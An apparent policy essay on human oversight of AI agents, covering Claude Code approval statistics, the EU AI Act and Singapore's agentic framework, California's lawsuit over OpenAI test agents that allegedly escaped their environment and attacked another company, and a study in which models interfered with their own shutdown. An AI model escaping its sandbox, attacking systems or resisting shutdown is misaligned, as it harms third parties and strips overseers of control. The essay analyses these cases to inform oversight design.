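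One reading is that experienced users have moved from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is a reasonable way to run a capable agent, but it relies on people noticing problems themselves. The ship experiments suggest that people don't do this reliably, especially when no alarm sounds.

Other explanations fit the figures too. Anthropic points out that manual approval is the default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. They may give the agent harder tasks, which give them more occasions to interrupt. The technology news site The Decoder stresses that interruptions increase little compared with the freedom users grant. Even at 9%, users let more than nine in ten turns finish without interrupting.

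Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest have grown quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few users will watch an agent for that long, though they can easily watch for 45 seconds. Someone who comes back from a meeting to find the work finished is inspecting it rather than supervising it.

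Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude did this more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These pauses hand control to the user without requiring the user to spot the model's uncertainty, but they don't help with mistakes the model doesn't detect.

All these numbers come from the company that sells the product, and neither Resilient Cyber nor The Decoder adds its own measurements. The numbers also cover mainly programmers, who can read what a coding agent has done, whereas a professional fuel buyer may be unable to check how an agent reached its price. The figures stop in January 2026. Much more capable models have appeared since, and people may well let them run for longer.

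Anthropic's remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people less often. One method is a sandbox, a closed space that keeps the agent's tools from doing harm outside it, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability. Another is auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. This gives a machine part of the power to refuse, which it uses as the developer has decided. That is sensible for routine commands, which people were approving without much thought, but a person should still have to agree to an irreversible action.

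### Oversight rules in Europe and Singapore

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general law on who must supervise an agent, but its main rules on oversight cover only "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The agents that buy fuel and write code would usually fall outside this category, though a third agent that sifted the company's job applications from deck officers would probably fall within it.

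Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They should also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a button or something similar. That is demanding for an agent, since a button that stopped it halfway through moving a database would not meet the requirement.

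Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

Neither article gives one person final authority. The deployer may assign oversight to several people and need not rank them. "Authority" in Article 26 is whatever the employer grants for the job, and nothing there stops a manager from overruling an overseer's decision. The Act requires a specific number of people only for systems that identify people remotely by biometrics, where lawmakers were more worried about one person's mistake than about two people disagreeing. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and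 border control.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Until 2 December 2027, a company that uses an agent to sift applications has no duty under these two articles.

Singapore's digital ministry launched guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

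Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* sets out the framework's four steps. A company should first assess the risks and limit what its agents can do. It should then make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train users. For the fuel-buying agent, a critical point might be any order above a certain value. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework also warns of automation bias, in which users over-trust a system that has performed well. The approval figures for Claude Code are at least consistent with that concern.

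This approach suits agents better than a rule that somebody must always be ready to take over, because it puts human attention where an error would be serious. But it leaves each organisation to decide who is accountable, and it does not protect that person's decision from the organisation. The voluntary MASS Code is clearer about who has the last word than the EU's law or Singapore's guide.

### California's case against OpenAI

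In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked another company's systems. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. The state relies on its law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to the community. It wants civil penalties and a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models.

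The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* puts the responsibility for the July attack on OpenAI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some safeguards when it experiments with models, and it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already got out. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when the victim told it, days later. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

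No court has tested these allegations. The part about detection has some support from Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others had contained it.

Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the idea that the agents themselves were to blame, saying "OpenAI is responsible" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The defendants are two OpenAI organisations and no individual engineers. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, although that case was criminal and this one is civil. OpenAI's alleged removal of safeguards for its tests does resemble Uber's decisions, though.

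Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's nonprofit control, makes a similar argument in more detail. It points out that employees decided how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume after an incomplete fix. By its count, the agents took over 17,000 actions during the attack. The attack lasted two and a half days, so they averaged about one action every 13 seconds, too fast for a person to review each one. The decisions people could control were those made before the test began, which is a good reason to concentrate on them.

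OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office on industry safety standards (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI also says it has improved safety since the summer. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

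Pusateri has a point about fairness, since a court order that binds one laboratory leaves its competitors free to carry on. But the reply is a weak defence to the main allegation, because if every laboratory had identified the problem, it is harder to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen it.

The case will be less informative about how to divide responsibility between companies, because OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents. If the shipping company's coding agent broke into a supplier's system, OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that the shipping company had given the agent too much access and assigned nobody to watch it. A ruling against OpenAI would not settle whether the developer or the shipping company should pay.

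### Command rules for agents

Researchers have proposed several rules for agents that resemble those for ships and aircraft. The evidence for them is uneven.

One proposal is to tie every agent to a named person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes digital credentials that record who delegated a task to an agent and what the agent may do. A fuel supplier could check them before accepting an order. The design extends login standards that websites already use, so companies could probably build it, but the named person might not be paying attention. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI ask only that at least one "human entity" be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. A company could presumably fill that role, which avoids scapegoating an employee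 but leaves the supplier without a specific person to contact.

The evidence for allowing only one controller at a time comes almost entirely from accidents with physical controls, such as those on the McCain and at Nogales. The same danger could arise in an office if one employee told a coding agent to install a change, another told it to remove the change, and the agent alternated between them. Software can easily enforce the rule by accepting instructions for a job from only one account. But anyone working on the job should be able to stop the agent, since a person who only stops it does not take control of it from anyone. The German law on driverless cars likewise makes stopping easier than moving on.

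A limit on agents per supervisor has more research behind it, though all of it on vehicles. The fan-out formula and the queues behind it should apply to any agent that needs a person's help. But a limit on agents doesn't control a supervisor's workload when one agent can start twenty more, so it would make more sense to limit how many requests each person has to judge. A supervisor who needs 90 seconds to read a request properly can handle at most 40 an hour, however many agents send them. Nobody has shown the right figure for office work. The company could find it by mixing harmful test requests in with the real ones and reducing the load until its supervisors catch them.

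The need for tested stop functions has the most direct evidence, because researchers have observed agents preventing a shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models interfered with the shutdown to complete the task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction not to. In some versions of the experiment, a model interfered in up to 97% of runs.

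The models are old, and newer ones may behave better or worse. The researchers also left the shutdown program where the agent could change it, which a sensible company would not do. The experiment is therefore best read as support for the MASS Code's requirement that an override be independent of the system it controls. The shipping company's supervisor should likewise be able to cut off the agents' access from an account the agents cannot reach.

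The company can test that arrangement on an ordinary working day by stopping a job at a random moment and checking whether any agents are still running, any records are only partly moved, or the supplier has received an unintended order. It should also have someone outside the company report a problem with an agent, and time how long the report takes to reach a person who can stop the agent.
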